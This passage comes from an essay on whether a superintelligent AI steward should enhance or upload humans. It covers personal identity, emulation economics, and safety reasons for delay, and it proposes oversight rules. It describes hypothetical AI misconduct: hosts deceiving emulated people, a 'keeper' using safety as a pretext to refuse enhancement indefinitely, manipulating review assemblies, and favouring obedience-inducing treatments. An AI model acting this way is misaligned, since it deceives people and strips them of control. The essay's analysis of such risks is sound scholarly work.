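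She might not own the software either. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that companies are unlikely to invest in emulation unless they have a good chance of owning what they develop. Even if the law gave Ruth full rights over her memories, a company could therefore own the program that turns her scan into a working mind, and she would need a licence to go on thinking.

The host would also control everything she saw and heard. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual world would need several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of what the simplest emulation in the table would need. A host with enough computing power to run Ruth would therefore have more than enough to deceive her. It could show her a city that had moved safely inland, or a vote that never took place. People outside could check such things for themselves, so an emulated person might be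 worse than they are at judging the AI's conduct, even if she is better at judging its arguments.

Law could reduce this dependence if somebody other than the host enforced it. A right to move to another host would help Ruth as a right to divorce would have helped Nora in Ibsen's play. Ruth could also keep backups with several hosts so that no single host could destroy her, but each could then run its copy without telling her. Encryption might prevent this if she alone held the key, though a superintelligence might find a way around it. If one superintelligence ran every host, she could not escape its control by moving.

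### Hanson's economy of copies

The economist Robin Hanson has described, most fully in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), what might happen if people could copy emulations freely. An emulated accountant might earn $50 an hour and need $2 an hour of computing power. Anyone who ran another copy of her and paid it $40 an hour would still make $8 an hour. Others could do the same for less, so the copies would compete until their pay fell close to $2, just enough to keep them running.

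Hanson expects employers to copy mainly the few hundred or so people best at this kind of life. Most emulations would work nearly all the time, typically at about a thousand times human speed. Many would exist only to finish a particular task, then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson does not think this would be a nightmare, because emulations would never need to go hungry or fall ill, and employers would choose people who liked to work. Biological humans could live on their investments, at least for a while. But Ruth would probably not be among the people worth copying, and the emulations of those people would have little time to steer civilization.

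Hanson's scenario assumes that emulations arrive before AI that can outperform them. If a superintelligence already existed, it could probably do the accountant's work with far less than $2 of computing power, and nobody would have a reason to hire her. Emulated people would have to live on savings or on whatever computing power the AI gave them. A steward could protect them from the competition Hanson describes by guaranteeing everyone a share of computing power, but they would then depend on it for the hardware they run on.

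Copying would also make it hard to share authority by voting. If every copy had a vote, a rich candidate could win an election by making a million copies of himself just before it. If all the copies shared one vote, a copy that had lived apart for centuries and come to disagree with the original would have almost no say. Limits on copying might avoid both problems, but people would have to agree on them before anyone had enough copies to outvote everyone else.

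## Whether the enhanced person is still the same person

An emulation of Ruth, the retired bus driver, might remember every route she drove and think a thousand times faster than she does. If it kept growing until it reached capability parity and could argue with the AI as an equal, it still might not be Ruth. In that case, the AI would have offered her a successor and described it as growth. Yudkowsky wanted people already alive to become Minds because they had never agreed to step aside for anyone else, so a successor would defeat the purpose. Slower methods raise the same doubt, since a treatment that alters her brain a little every year could also eventually produce a different person.

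### Two meanings of "the same person"

*Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity* (DeGrazia, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of identity that are often confused in worries about enhancement. Numerical identity is the relation a thing has to itself over time, as when a flower opens, fades and wilts but remains one flower. Narrative identity is a person's idea of who she is, including her central values, the story she tells about her life, and the people and roles she identifies with. A teenager who asks "Who am I?" is asking about her narrative identity.

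DeGrazia uses the distinction between narrative and numerical identity to argue against the common view that enhancement is terrible because it changes a person's identity. Enhancement may well change narrative identity, but so does getting fit or mastering a new skill. The terrible thing would be to end someone's numerical identity, because she would no longer exist.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to remain the same individual over time, which they call numerical identity. On psychological accounts, a person continues to exist as long as her mind has some continuity, either in her memories, intentions and character or in a basic capacity such as consciousness. On biological accounts, she continues to exist as long as her body is alive, even in a permanent coma. DeGrazia prefers the biological account but thinks a person would survive cognitive enhancement on either account, since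 she would remember her life before the treatment and keep most of her intentions.

He also doubts that intelligence is part of a core self that should not be altered even with the person's consent. Parents try to make their children cleverer and retired people do crosswords to stay sharp, and nobody objects. Genetic treatment would change the same brain by different means. But his example is an academic who wants to improve her average memory and sleep a couple of hours less a night. An enhancement large enough for her to match a superintelligence might leave her with few of her old intentions, which would make his argument much weaker on a psychological account of identity.

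Which offers are dangerous also depends on which account is right. If the biological account is right, Ruth would survive any treatment that kept her body alive, however strange her mind became, but a scan that destroyed her brain would kill her. If a psychological account is right, she might survive the scan but not a large enough enhancement. Someone who cannot decide between the accounts has reason to prefer moderate changes to a living brain, because a person would survive those on either account.

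### How much has to remain

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most later work on the subject, distinguished two relations between an earlier mind and a later one. They are psychologically connected if direct links join them, as when the later mind remembers the earlier one's experience or carries out its intention. They are psychologically continuous if a chain of overlapping strong connections joins them, even if they share no direct link. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being fifty, at fifty she remembered being twenty-five, and at twenty-five she remembered being six.

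Enhancement in steps could preserve continuity while destroying connectedness. Suppose each step preserves 95% of a person's memories, aims and traits, and the losses fall evenly on whatever she has at the time. Then:

share of the original remaining after n steps = 0.95ⁿ

About 60% remains after ten steps, less than half after fourteen, and about 0.6% after a hundred. Although each step preserves most of what came before it, the being at the end has almost nothing in common with the woman who agreed to start.

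Smaller steps would not prevent this by themselves. A hundred steps that each preserve 99.5% of Ruth's mind would leave about 60% of the original, about the same as ten steps that each preserve 95%. What the steps change matters more. If they always spared the half of her mind that she cares about most, at least half would remain however many steps she took. Enhancement can also add to a mind without removing anything. If Ruth kept every memory and aim while her mind grew a hundredfold, all of her would survive as 1% of a much larger person, though that 1% might have little influence on what the larger person did.

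Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity, and he thought connectedness mattered more. Imagine that surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, since they are two people. But if only one half had survived, most people would say that the man had survived, and it seems odd to say that he died because both halves survived.

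Whether the chain or the overlap should matter more to Ruth depends on what she wants from the offer. An unbroken chain is probably enough to settle who owns her house. But if she hopes that someone who loves her granddaughter will help decide what becomes of the galaxy, a chain that ends in a being without that love doesn't fulfill her hope. So for sharing control, the overlap seems more important than the chain, and overlap in values seems most important.

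However, people who look forward to enhancement may not be able to rely on Parfit. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that believing one could become posthuman requires a view like his, on which a person is a pattern of psychological or physical features. But it argues that wanting to become posthuman makes sense only on the more intuitive view he rejected, because one's own survival matters only on that view. Ruth might reply that she wants her love for her granddaughter to last, whether or not the being who has it is strictly her. That wish is coherent, but a successor who was not Ruth could fulfil it.

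### Scanning, replacing and copying

Uploading changes what a mind runs on, even if it changes nothing else. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks whether an upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the same person who was uploaded.

Chalmers asks whether a person would stay conscious if devices replaced her neurons one at a time, each responding to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. Her behaviour would never change, so she would go on saying that she is conscious. If her experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron must have ended it. If it faded, at some stage she would sincerely report colours while seeing, say, in black and white. Chalmers finds both outcomes very hard to believe and concludes that her experience would continue. His argument assumes that a device can copy everything relevant about a neuron, which nobody has shown. Those who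 think only living tissue can be conscious could also reject his conclusion by accepting one of the two outcomes.

An upload could be conscious without being Ruth. An exact twin would have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Ruth and spared the twin, Ruth would be dead. Chalmers illustrates the case against survival with a man called Dave. If a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming it, it seems natural to say that the man who walks out of the clinic is Dave and the upload is someone else. If the upload isn't Dave while his body is alive, it is hard to see how destroying his body could make the upload Dave.

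On one view, a person survives as whatever continues him most closely, so Dave would survive as the upload if his body were gone. Whether the upload is Dave would then depend on whether his body survived, which many people find unacceptable. Chalmers thinks it is better to treat copying as a case of division, like Parfit's, in which Dave survives as both the body and the upload.

The case for survival starts with gradual replacement. Suppose silicon replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month. He is surely still Dave after the first month, and no later month seems to be the one that kills him, so he seems to still be Dave when he is fully uploaded after a hundred months. The same process could take hours, minutes or seconds, until it hardly differs from replacing the whole brain at once. A doubter can reply that a person survives because of the intermediate stages, much as a ship stays the same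 ship when sailors replace its planks one by one, while a replica built from scratch is a new ship.

Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive being uploaded by a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate to have one. He would happily upload gradually if his biological body were becoming too slow. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 38% thought, or leaned towards thinking, that someone would survive a teleporter that rebuilt him from new matter, while 31% thought he would die.

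The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that even gradual uploading would preserve the person. Ordinary objects travel along a continuous path, but a scan moves only information and leaves the brain behind in slices. She and Joseph Corabi argue that gradual uploading has the same fault, since each step also destroys a piece of the brain and replaces it with a substitute. This objection seems stronger when the substitute is a program on a distant computer than when it is a device in the neuron's old place, because bodies replace their own matter all the time and nobody thinks that this kills people.

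In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract thing, like the text of a novel rather than a printed copy. There could then be many instances of Ruth, just as there can be many copies of a novel. But most theories of personal identity treat a mind as a particular thing, and he argues that on those theories nobody could be uploaded.

A scan that leaves the brain intact avoids the risk of death, but it may not give Ruth what she was promised. Her upload might join the government of the solar system while she stayed at home, her memory and bad knee no better than before, and to her the upload would seem like a different person.

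### What people count as the same person

Psychologists have asked people without philosophical training which changes would make someone a different person. In one of five experiments by Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car crash. They rated their agreement that he was "still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). Each participant read one version of the story:

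| Jim after the operation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.3 |
| Cannot recognize objects | 2.7 |
| Has lost his memories | 3.7 |
| Has lost all desires | 3.7 |
| Has lost his conscience | 4.8 |

In another of the experiments, which is closer to cognitive enhancement, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated, from 0 to 100%, how much various changes would alter his true self. Moral changes averaged 62%, compared with 38% for changes in basic abilities such as attention and planning. Becoming cruel scored 71%, compared with 39% for becoming better at planning ahead. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online record of repeated experiments, lists a successful replication from 2025.

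If these ratings are a guide, Ruth's friends would accept a much cleverer Ruth as long as she stayed kind. But a treatment aimed at intelligence might also change her morals. If she understood far more, she might change her mind about what she owed her friends or whether their troubles mattered.

People also see someone as closer to the same person after a change for the better than after a change for the worse. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) tested this with the story of Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his brain in 1848 and whose friends reportedly said he was "no longer Gage". Half of the 140 participants read about a kind man whom the accident made cruel, and the rest read about a cruel man whom it made kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the average rating was 3.26 for the man who became cruel and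 2.61 for the man who became kind.

Tobia found a similar difference with one of Parfit's examples. A young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit land and arranges to give it to the peasants. He makes his wife promise not to let him cancel the gift if he loses his ideals, because he believes he would then no longer be himself. Participants were more willing to call the older man a different person in this version than in one where he first opposed the gift and later favoured it.

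Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* extended the test to a practical decision. In its scenario, a research volunteer's character changes after brain surgery, and he asks the researchers to destroy the data they collected from him earlier. Participants were more willing to agree that he was the same person, and so could withdraw the data, if he had become kind than if he had become cruel. One likely reason is that people think of a person's true self as good. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self* records a 2025 replication in which people again saw moral improvements as truer to the self than moral declines.

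This tendency would favour anyone offering enhancement, because calling a change an improvement may make people more likely to believe that the person survives it, whether or not she does.

The participants may not have been judging survival. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated Tobia's first experiment and found the same difference in ratings. They also asked how many people the story described, apart from the doctors and two characters who discuss the case. In both versions, more than 90% of the participants included in the analysis said one. In an adaptation of the story about Jim, 93% counted one person even when he had no conscience afterwards. So when people say someone is no longer the same, they usually seem to mean that he has changed a great deal, as one might say of a friend back from a war.

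Surveys like these can show which changes would upset Ruth's family and which traits she might want to protect, but not whether she would survive, because they only record people's opinions. Chalmers expects that most people would stop worrying once they had friends who had uploaded gradually and were behaving normally. He is probably right about what they would believe, but an upload that was not Ruth would also behave normally and sincerely insist that it was her.

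### Agreeing to a life nobody can imagine

Even if Ruth would survive being enhanced, she might not know what she was agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like in a way nothing else could, and also changes her main preferences and aims. Paul's standard example is having a first child, but she also uses the example of becoming a vampire. People usually make a big decision by picturing each outcome and choosing the one they like best. Someone considering becoming a vampire cannot picture that life, and if she goes ahead, she will judge it by a vampire's tastes. Ruth would be in the same position if the steward offered to enhance her.

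The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Someone who helped raise a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent, and someone who has eaten red and green grapes can fairly guess how a yellow one tastes. Perhaps Ruth could judge a small improvement in memory from how she feels after a good night's sleep. These replies are weakest for a new sense, such as sight for someone born blind, and a mind as capable as a superintelligence's would probably be even further from Ruth's experience.

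Someone considering enhancement could ask people who had already been enhanced, unless she was the first. But their answers might not apply to her. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that if half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a pregnant woman cannot conclude that she has a one-half chance of finding it so unless she knows that she is not in a group for whom the figure is different. If the first thousand people to accept enhancement were young mathematicians, a retired bus driver might learn very little from their reports.

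Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience because they want to discover what it is like and who they would become. Ruth could give informed consent on that basis, since she would know she was agreeing to a discovery. If a steward promised that she would love the experience, it would be asking her to agree to a promised outcome instead.

Taking small steps helps only partly. The encyclopedia's example is love. Smiling at someone new, or having coffee or dinner with them, does not transform anybody, yet after decades together a couple may find that they could never have imagined the life they now have. Ruth could likewise understand each step of her enhancement well enough to agree to it without ever having agreed to the overall result.

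### The reply from growing up

Bostrom's comparison of enhancement with growing up suggests an answer to these doubts. A six-year-old doesn't know what adult love or ambition is like, and she would be bored by how she will spend her evenings as an adult. Adults remember almost nothing from before the age of about three. Yet people survive growing up, so lost memories, new desires and ignorance of what lies ahead are not enough to make a change a kind of death.

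This reply works well against the claim that nobody can survive a great change or benefit from one, but less well as a defence of any particular offer. A small child has few settled commitments to lose, whereas Ruth has spent seventy years acquiring hers. A child also grows into adulthood, which billions of people have experienced, and is surrounded by adults who know what it is like, but no human has lived as the equal of a superintelligence.

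Growing up also differs from enhancement when it comes to consent. Nobody needs to ask children whether they agree to grow up, because they cannot remain children and would be badly off if they did. Ruth can stay as she is, so the fact that children benefit from growing up without consenting to it is no reason to enhance her without her consent.

### What a careful offer would include

If a careful steward was still unsure whether Ruth would survive a destructive scan, it would tell her so. Some people might choose to leave a successor, as parents do, but they should know that this may be what they are choosing. Gradual replacement, where possible, would be safer than scanning on most of the views above, and Ruth could stop halfway.

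Each step should be small enough for Ruth to judge it by her experience of the one before. She could ask the steward to treat certain things as fixed, such as her affection for her granddaughter, and to warn her if a step was likely to weaken them. The steward should also track the total change. Long pauses between steps would give her time to notice what had changed. Her friends might notice changes she could not, because she would be judging them with the mind they had altered.

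Giving an enhanced person a way back is harder than it sounds. In Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon* (1966), surgery makes a man with an intellectual disability brilliant, and then the effect wears off. Tobia notes that readers tend to see him as the same man while he improves, but see his decline as something like a death, although it returns him almost to where he began. If Ruth's enhancement were reversed after a month, she might lose a few ideas, but after twenty years she could lose most of what she had come to know and care about.

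She would also have to decide in advance who could order the reversal. If the enhanced Ruth alone could order it, she might never want to, even if she had lost everything the original Ruth valued. If the original Ruth's instructions were binding, she would be in the position of the young Russian, and someone would have to enforce them against a cleverer Ruth who was begging to be left alone. A reasonable compromise might make the original Ruth's instructions binding for a short trial period after each step, with people she trusted to carry them out, and then leave the decision to the enhanced Ruth.

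## Safety reasons to delay or refuse enhancement

Even if Ruth, the retired bus driver, accepted the risk of becoming someone else, a caring AI could still hesitate to enhance her, because it would also have to consider the people who would live with whoever she became. Philosophers and AI researchers have described several dangers that might lead it to make people wait.

### Why harm is easier than help

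In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that it is dangerous to make people cleverer without also making them morally better. They claimed that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Cleverer people would speed up science, which puts greater harm within reach of small groups. Among billions of people, a few will want to cause such harm, and nobody yet knows how to improve human morals enough to prevent this. Harris (2010) quotes their argument and then criticizes it in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*.

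Harris called the claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit absurd, citing a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in December 2009. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that opportunities to save so many people are rare and nobody can arrange them, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stand and falls if someone removes one. Someone who destroyed all life on Earth would also take away its entire future, while someone who stopped him would have saved it only until the next threat.

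Some invented figures show how enhancement could make this worse. Suppose one person in a million would like to destroy a city, and one in 100,000 knows how. In a world of 8 billion people, 8,000 would want to do it, but if the two traits are unrelated, there is only about an 8% chance that any of them would know how. If enhancement gave everyone the knowledge, all 8,000 could act.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and says we were lucky that bombs are hard to make. His hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely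 likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

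Cleverer people would presumably invent new technologies faster, including dangerous ones. They might also invent defences faster, so it matters which come first. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. A benevolent superintelligence could follow this advice by improving the world's defences against engineered diseases before it made millions of people clever enough to design one.

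### Waiting for better people

As a remedy, Persson and Savulescu propose improving people's morals biologically, for instance with drugs that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Bostrom's estimates suggest this would have to work on almost everyone. He thinks halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might reduce the danger from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10%, because a single attacker might be enough.

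Persson and Savulescu deny that they want to put cognitive enhancement on hold, since scientists may need it to discover how to improve morals. Gordon and Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, think Persson and Savulescu's argument still leads to a "spinning wheel of delays", in which cognitive enhancement has to wait for better morals, better morals for scientific advances, and scientific advances for cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese propose enhancing only the researchers who work on moral enhancement first. Once a safe and effective method of moral enhancement exists, anyone could have cognitive enhancement, provided they accepted moral enhancement first.

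A steward could do the research itself, so it would not need to enhance the researchers. But it would then decide what counts as a moral improvement. A treatment that made people more obedient might look much like one that made them kinder, and a steward would probably prefer obedience.

### Whoever rises first

Zubon warned that someone would always want to grow "really really fast", but also found it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others were not ready for anyone so clever. Yudkowsky's reply in the comments on *Amputation of Destiny* gives a reason for such a restriction. If some people can gain power as fast as they like, others may have to grow faster than they want to keep up. Limiting the fastest could leave everyone else freer to choose their own pace.

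A later commenter objected to Yudkowsky's idea of slowing fast growers' subjective time, because people living at different speeds could hardly talk to each other and society would splinter. The commenter also considered raising everyone to the same ever-higher standard, but thought this would make it almost impossible for anyone to stand out.

The first person to be enhanced might also seize power. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that early users of enhancement may be unusually reckless, overconfident or willing to break rules, since more cautious people would hold back. If these early users formed a close community, they might share the same mistakes and fail to correct one another, while everyone else trusted them too much.

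Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another supplement to their book, they propose shutting down the leading AI companies and then enhancing researchers, who might eventually work out how to build a safe superintelligence. They think the danger is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, become smarter only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

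These conditions would help, but someone planning to seize power could first give generously to charity for years. Slow steps give others time to notice a change in her, which is useful only if they can still stop her. Yudkowsky and Soares also have modest enhancement in mind, perhaps one or two steps beyond Einstein. They expect such people to be safer than an AI because their brains and emotions would be much like everyone else's. That similarity is much less reassuring if someone keeps growing until she is as capable as a superintelligence.

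A steward could stop a coup by anyone much weaker than itself. The first person to be enhanced would become a serious threat to others when her abilities approached the steward's, or when the steward began handing authority to people who could not resist her.

### When only some people can have it

Yudkowsky and Soares would choose whom to enhance, but Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting enhancement to good people would be largely unworkable and morally fraught. It would also cause conflict, and the people left out would have a fair complaint. They might stop believing they had any say in the future and give up trying to influence it.

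Defenders of unequal access can argue that one person's enhancement often helps others. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* reports Buchanan's argument that enhanced people would be more productive, which could lower prices, speed up science and help with pandemics. But a steward could provide most of these benefits without enhancing anyone. Inequality also does more damage when the purpose of enhancement is to share control than it does in ordinary medicine. Ruth loses nothing when a neighbour gets a stronger heart, but if that neighbour could win every argument about the future of their city, she might have no influence over it even though she could still vote.

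This is a reason to offer enhancement to everyone at about the same time, but not to wait until everyone accepts. Mr Bloggs intends to stay as he is, and if his neighbours had to wait for him, his decision would prevent them from being enhanced too.

### Cleverer but not wiser

Benson-Tilsen generally favours enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he says he has always taken it for granted that increasing humanity's brainpower is good. In the second part, he collects every reason he can find why it might increase existential risk, here mainly the danger that people will build an AI that kills everyone. He doesn't believe all of them, though some give him pause.

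The main safety reason to delay or refuse enhancement is that greater intelligence does not help every kind of work equally. People trying to make AI more powerful have plenty of experiments to run, and can work in parallel and often combine their ideas. Those trying to make it safe have fewer useful experiments and must understand many failed approaches before they can contribute. Regulation depends heavily on persuading people and giving them time to take in the danger. If a new generation were much cleverer, the dangerous research might therefore speed up more than the work of controlling it.

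Enhancement might also raise IQ more than wisdom, because IQ is easier to measure and so would be easier to raise. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. One reader of the essay pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. This is weak evidence, because many may have considered the danger and judged it differently, but it suggests that a high IQ is not enough to make people agree about which dangers matter.

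People's values may also drift as their minds change. Parents, teachers and courts have long experience teaching values to people within the ordinary range of intelligence and noticing when those people lie, but they might do both badly with someone far outside that range. Someone who is nearly always right when others disagree with her might stop listening to them. If Ruth gradually lost interest in her neighbours, they would be in more danger than before, because she would also have more power over their lives.

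Benson-Tilsen notes that these worries offer a reply to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Society has adapted to people as they are, so their present level of intelligence might be best for controlling dangerous technology. But institutions can presumably adapt again, so this reply counts more against sudden enhancement than against enhancement in general.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes an AI designed to hold off any rapid growth in intelligence until people understand it better. Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that humans are increasingly unable to monitor it. He also thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that stayed friendly.

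The nanny would be perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a huge number of robots, and work to abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death. It would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. That might well include technology for enhancing a person until she could outwit it. But it would also have strong inhibitions against rapidly changing its own intelligence and against doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would have to give up control within 200 years.

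Goertzel compares his proposed AI Nanny to a human nanny, who watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. But the AI Nanny would hand over control to a more intelligent AI, and people would spend the 200 years before the handover working out what that AI should be like. They would gain knowledge without necessarily becoming more capable. Goertzel hopes for growth afterwards, and would like some copies of himself to merge gradually with powerful AIs while others stay much as he is.

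His answers to objections show how a temporary AI nanny could go wrong. If people solved the problem after 20 years, they would still have to wait the remaining 180, which he thinks would be tolerable because they would be alive and having a good time. If they had not solved it after 200 years, they could launch the nanny again. If someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, it would be too late, and his whole reply is "Oops." His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold off superintelligence forever.

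LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who think that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If so, the nanny would not give its builders much extra time. The objection doesn't apply to someone already living under a steward, because its builders have succeeded.

### Preventing harm without preventing growth

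A steward that can prevent catastrophes has less reason to stop people from gaining the ability to cause them. Bostrom says devastation is likely unless the world leaves its semi-anarchic condition, and a world under a capable steward would already have left it. The steward could intercept attackers, settle disputes between states and restrict access to dangerous equipment. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine for it. Ruth could then learn all of biology without being able to build a virus at home.

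In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu describe a more drastic kind of prevention, which they call the God Machine. It would monitor everyone's thoughts but intervene only when someone was about to commit an atrocity such as murder or torture, by changing the person's mind unnoticed. People would still be free to commit petty theft and learn from it. The design doesn't require people to stay at their present level of intelligence.

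But in *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow argues that even a machine that intervened only to prevent wrongdoing might make people unfree, since somebody would hold power over them. Guarding laboratories intrudes much less than reading minds, so a steward should try it first.

Prevention also works only while the steward is far more capable than the people it watches. Goertzel compares his nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, but the comparison fails once the chimps are nearly as clever as their supervisor. Safety is therefore a weak reason to keep people below threshold competence, since someone can learn to check the AI's decisions without becoming able to overpower it. It is a much stronger reason to be cautious about the last steps towards parity.

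### Telling a delay from a refusal

A keeper could cite every one of these dangers, and they would be just as real. Colonial powers also said that their subjects were not ready, until Resolution 1514 rejected this as a pretext for delaying independence. People who could not judge the reasons themselves would have to look at how the AI acted on them. Five conditions would make a delay harder to turn into a refusal:

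- **Published reasons.** The AI says which danger it fears and releases the evidence. If it cannot publish the details of a weapon, it shows them to outsiders whom it did not choose.
- **Criteria fixed in advance.** It says beforehand what result would end the wait, so that it cannot invent a new worry each time people meet the old one.
- **Equal treatment.** It applies the same rules to everyone, including people who criticize it. If it fears rapid growth in intelligence, it limits its own growth as well or explains why it must not.
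- **Outside review.** Someone else decides whether people have met the criteria, using data that the AI did not collect.
- **An end date.** The restrictions lapse unless people renew them.

Gordon and Ragonese's plan sets its criterion in advance. The second stage begins if and only if moral enhancement is safe and effective. But it could be hard to say when a treatment is safe enough, and a guardian that judged this alone could postpone the second stage indefinitely. Persson and Savulescu's God Machine shows how outside review can fall short. When Harris asked how anyone could challenge the machine, they suggested regular review by an elected assembly. But the machine would intervene if the assembly tried to permit certain acts, such as torturing innocent people. Persson and Savulescu have a good reason for this limit, since voters can make terrible choices, but the same design would let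 a guardian protect its own rules from review.

Suppose a steward has a treatment that would noticeably improve an adult's memory and reasoning, and announces this schedule:

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The steward publishes its evidence, its worries and the results that would settle them |
| 1 | A public lottery picks 2,000 applicants, half to have the treatment now and half to wait |
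| 4 | A panel that the steward did not appoint compares the two groups |
| 5 to 9 | If the results are good, the treatment opens to all adults, by lottery while places are short |
| 10 | All restrictions lapse, unless a citizens' assembly renews them for two years, which it may do twice |

The lottery treats applicants equally and keeps the steward from picking its friends for treatment. It also makes the two groups comparable, because they should differ only by chance. The panel could hire its own researchers to test whether treated people had become less honest, and could ask those people's friends whether they had become less considerate. If they had, the assembly could extend the restrictions while the steward improved the treatment. In an emergency the steward could suspend the programme for a month, but only the panel could extend the suspension. The restrictions would end by year 14,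 however often the assembly renewed them.

The steward should choose its criteria carefully, because some would be impossible to meet. If none of the 1,000 treated people tried to commit mass murder, researchers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. To show that the rate was below one in a million, they would need about three million people and no incidents. A steward that demanded such proof before treating more than 1,000 people would in effect be refusing, even if it sincerely wanted to be safe. The steward should instead use the trial to look for common problems and guard against rare attackers in other ways, such as controlling dangerous materials.

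The schedule also could not stop a superintelligence from ignoring the panel and the end date, but that would break a public promise that people could understand without knowing any neuroscience. The superintelligence could break the promise less openly by influencing the assembly's votes on renewal, so the assembly would need advisers it did not control.

Ruth is about seventy and might be eighty-four when the last restriction ends. An equal lottery would give her the same chance as a woman of twenty, who can easily wait. The rules could give older applicants better odds, but the steward should announce this in year 0, before anyone knows who has applied.

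## What an offer of enhancement would prove

Suppose the AI keeps to its schedule and Ruth, the retired bus driver, gets her treatment. Her memory improves, but she may still wonder why the AI helped her. A steward would help for her sake, and a keeper might help to win her trust. Economists and biologists have studied the similar problem of how to judge a hidden quality from behaviour that a pretender could copy.

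### Signals that a pretender cannot afford

Employers often cannot tell how productive a worker is before hiring him. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how education could help them tell even if it taught nothing useful. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, counting effort as well as money, and the more productive workers half as much.

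If the employer asks for 1.5 units, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to raise his pay by 1, so he doesn't enrol. A more productive worker would spend only 0.75 for the same rise, so she does. The employer can then tell them apart, as he could with any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If he asked for less than 1, everybody would enrol and he couldn't tell who was more productive.

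The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that some animals' displays are reliable because they handicap the animal that makes them. *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) developed a mathematical version of this idea. In the model, a signal stays reliable only if it handicaps the animal that makes it, and handicaps worse animals more. One of the paper's examples is an antelope that jumps high while fleeing from a lion. Jumping slows it down, which is more dangerous for a weak antelope than for a strong one, so the lion may do better to chase an animal that doesn't jump.

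Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that Grafen's model, which he thought vindicated Zahavi, supports a different idea. In their view, waste does not make a signal honest. They report that the losses honest signallers actually incur are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, which can also depend on how much different signallers stand to gain. A steward would therefore not have to suffer to prove its goodwill. If it wants people to share control, it may lose nothing it cares about by sharing. The strength of that proof depends on whether a keeper would lose more by sharing control than it would gain from people's trust.

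### Why generosity may prove little

A superintelligence would need very few of its resources to look after people well, so most gifts would use almost none of them. Ruth's treatment might take more research, but a keeper could easily spare the resources for that too.

A keeper might even profit from helping people grow. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, argues that a self-interested superintelligence may have reason to nurture people because it benefits from their output, much as a farmer benefits from vaccinating his cows. It might also bind itself to a fixed tax rate, or to a fair procedure for taking property, so that people would produce more for it to tax. An offer of enhancement may therefore not distinguish a keeper from a benevolent superintelligence. Spence noticed the same difficulty with education. If it raises productivity enough to pay for itself,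 everyone will get it, and employers can no longer use it to tell workers apart.

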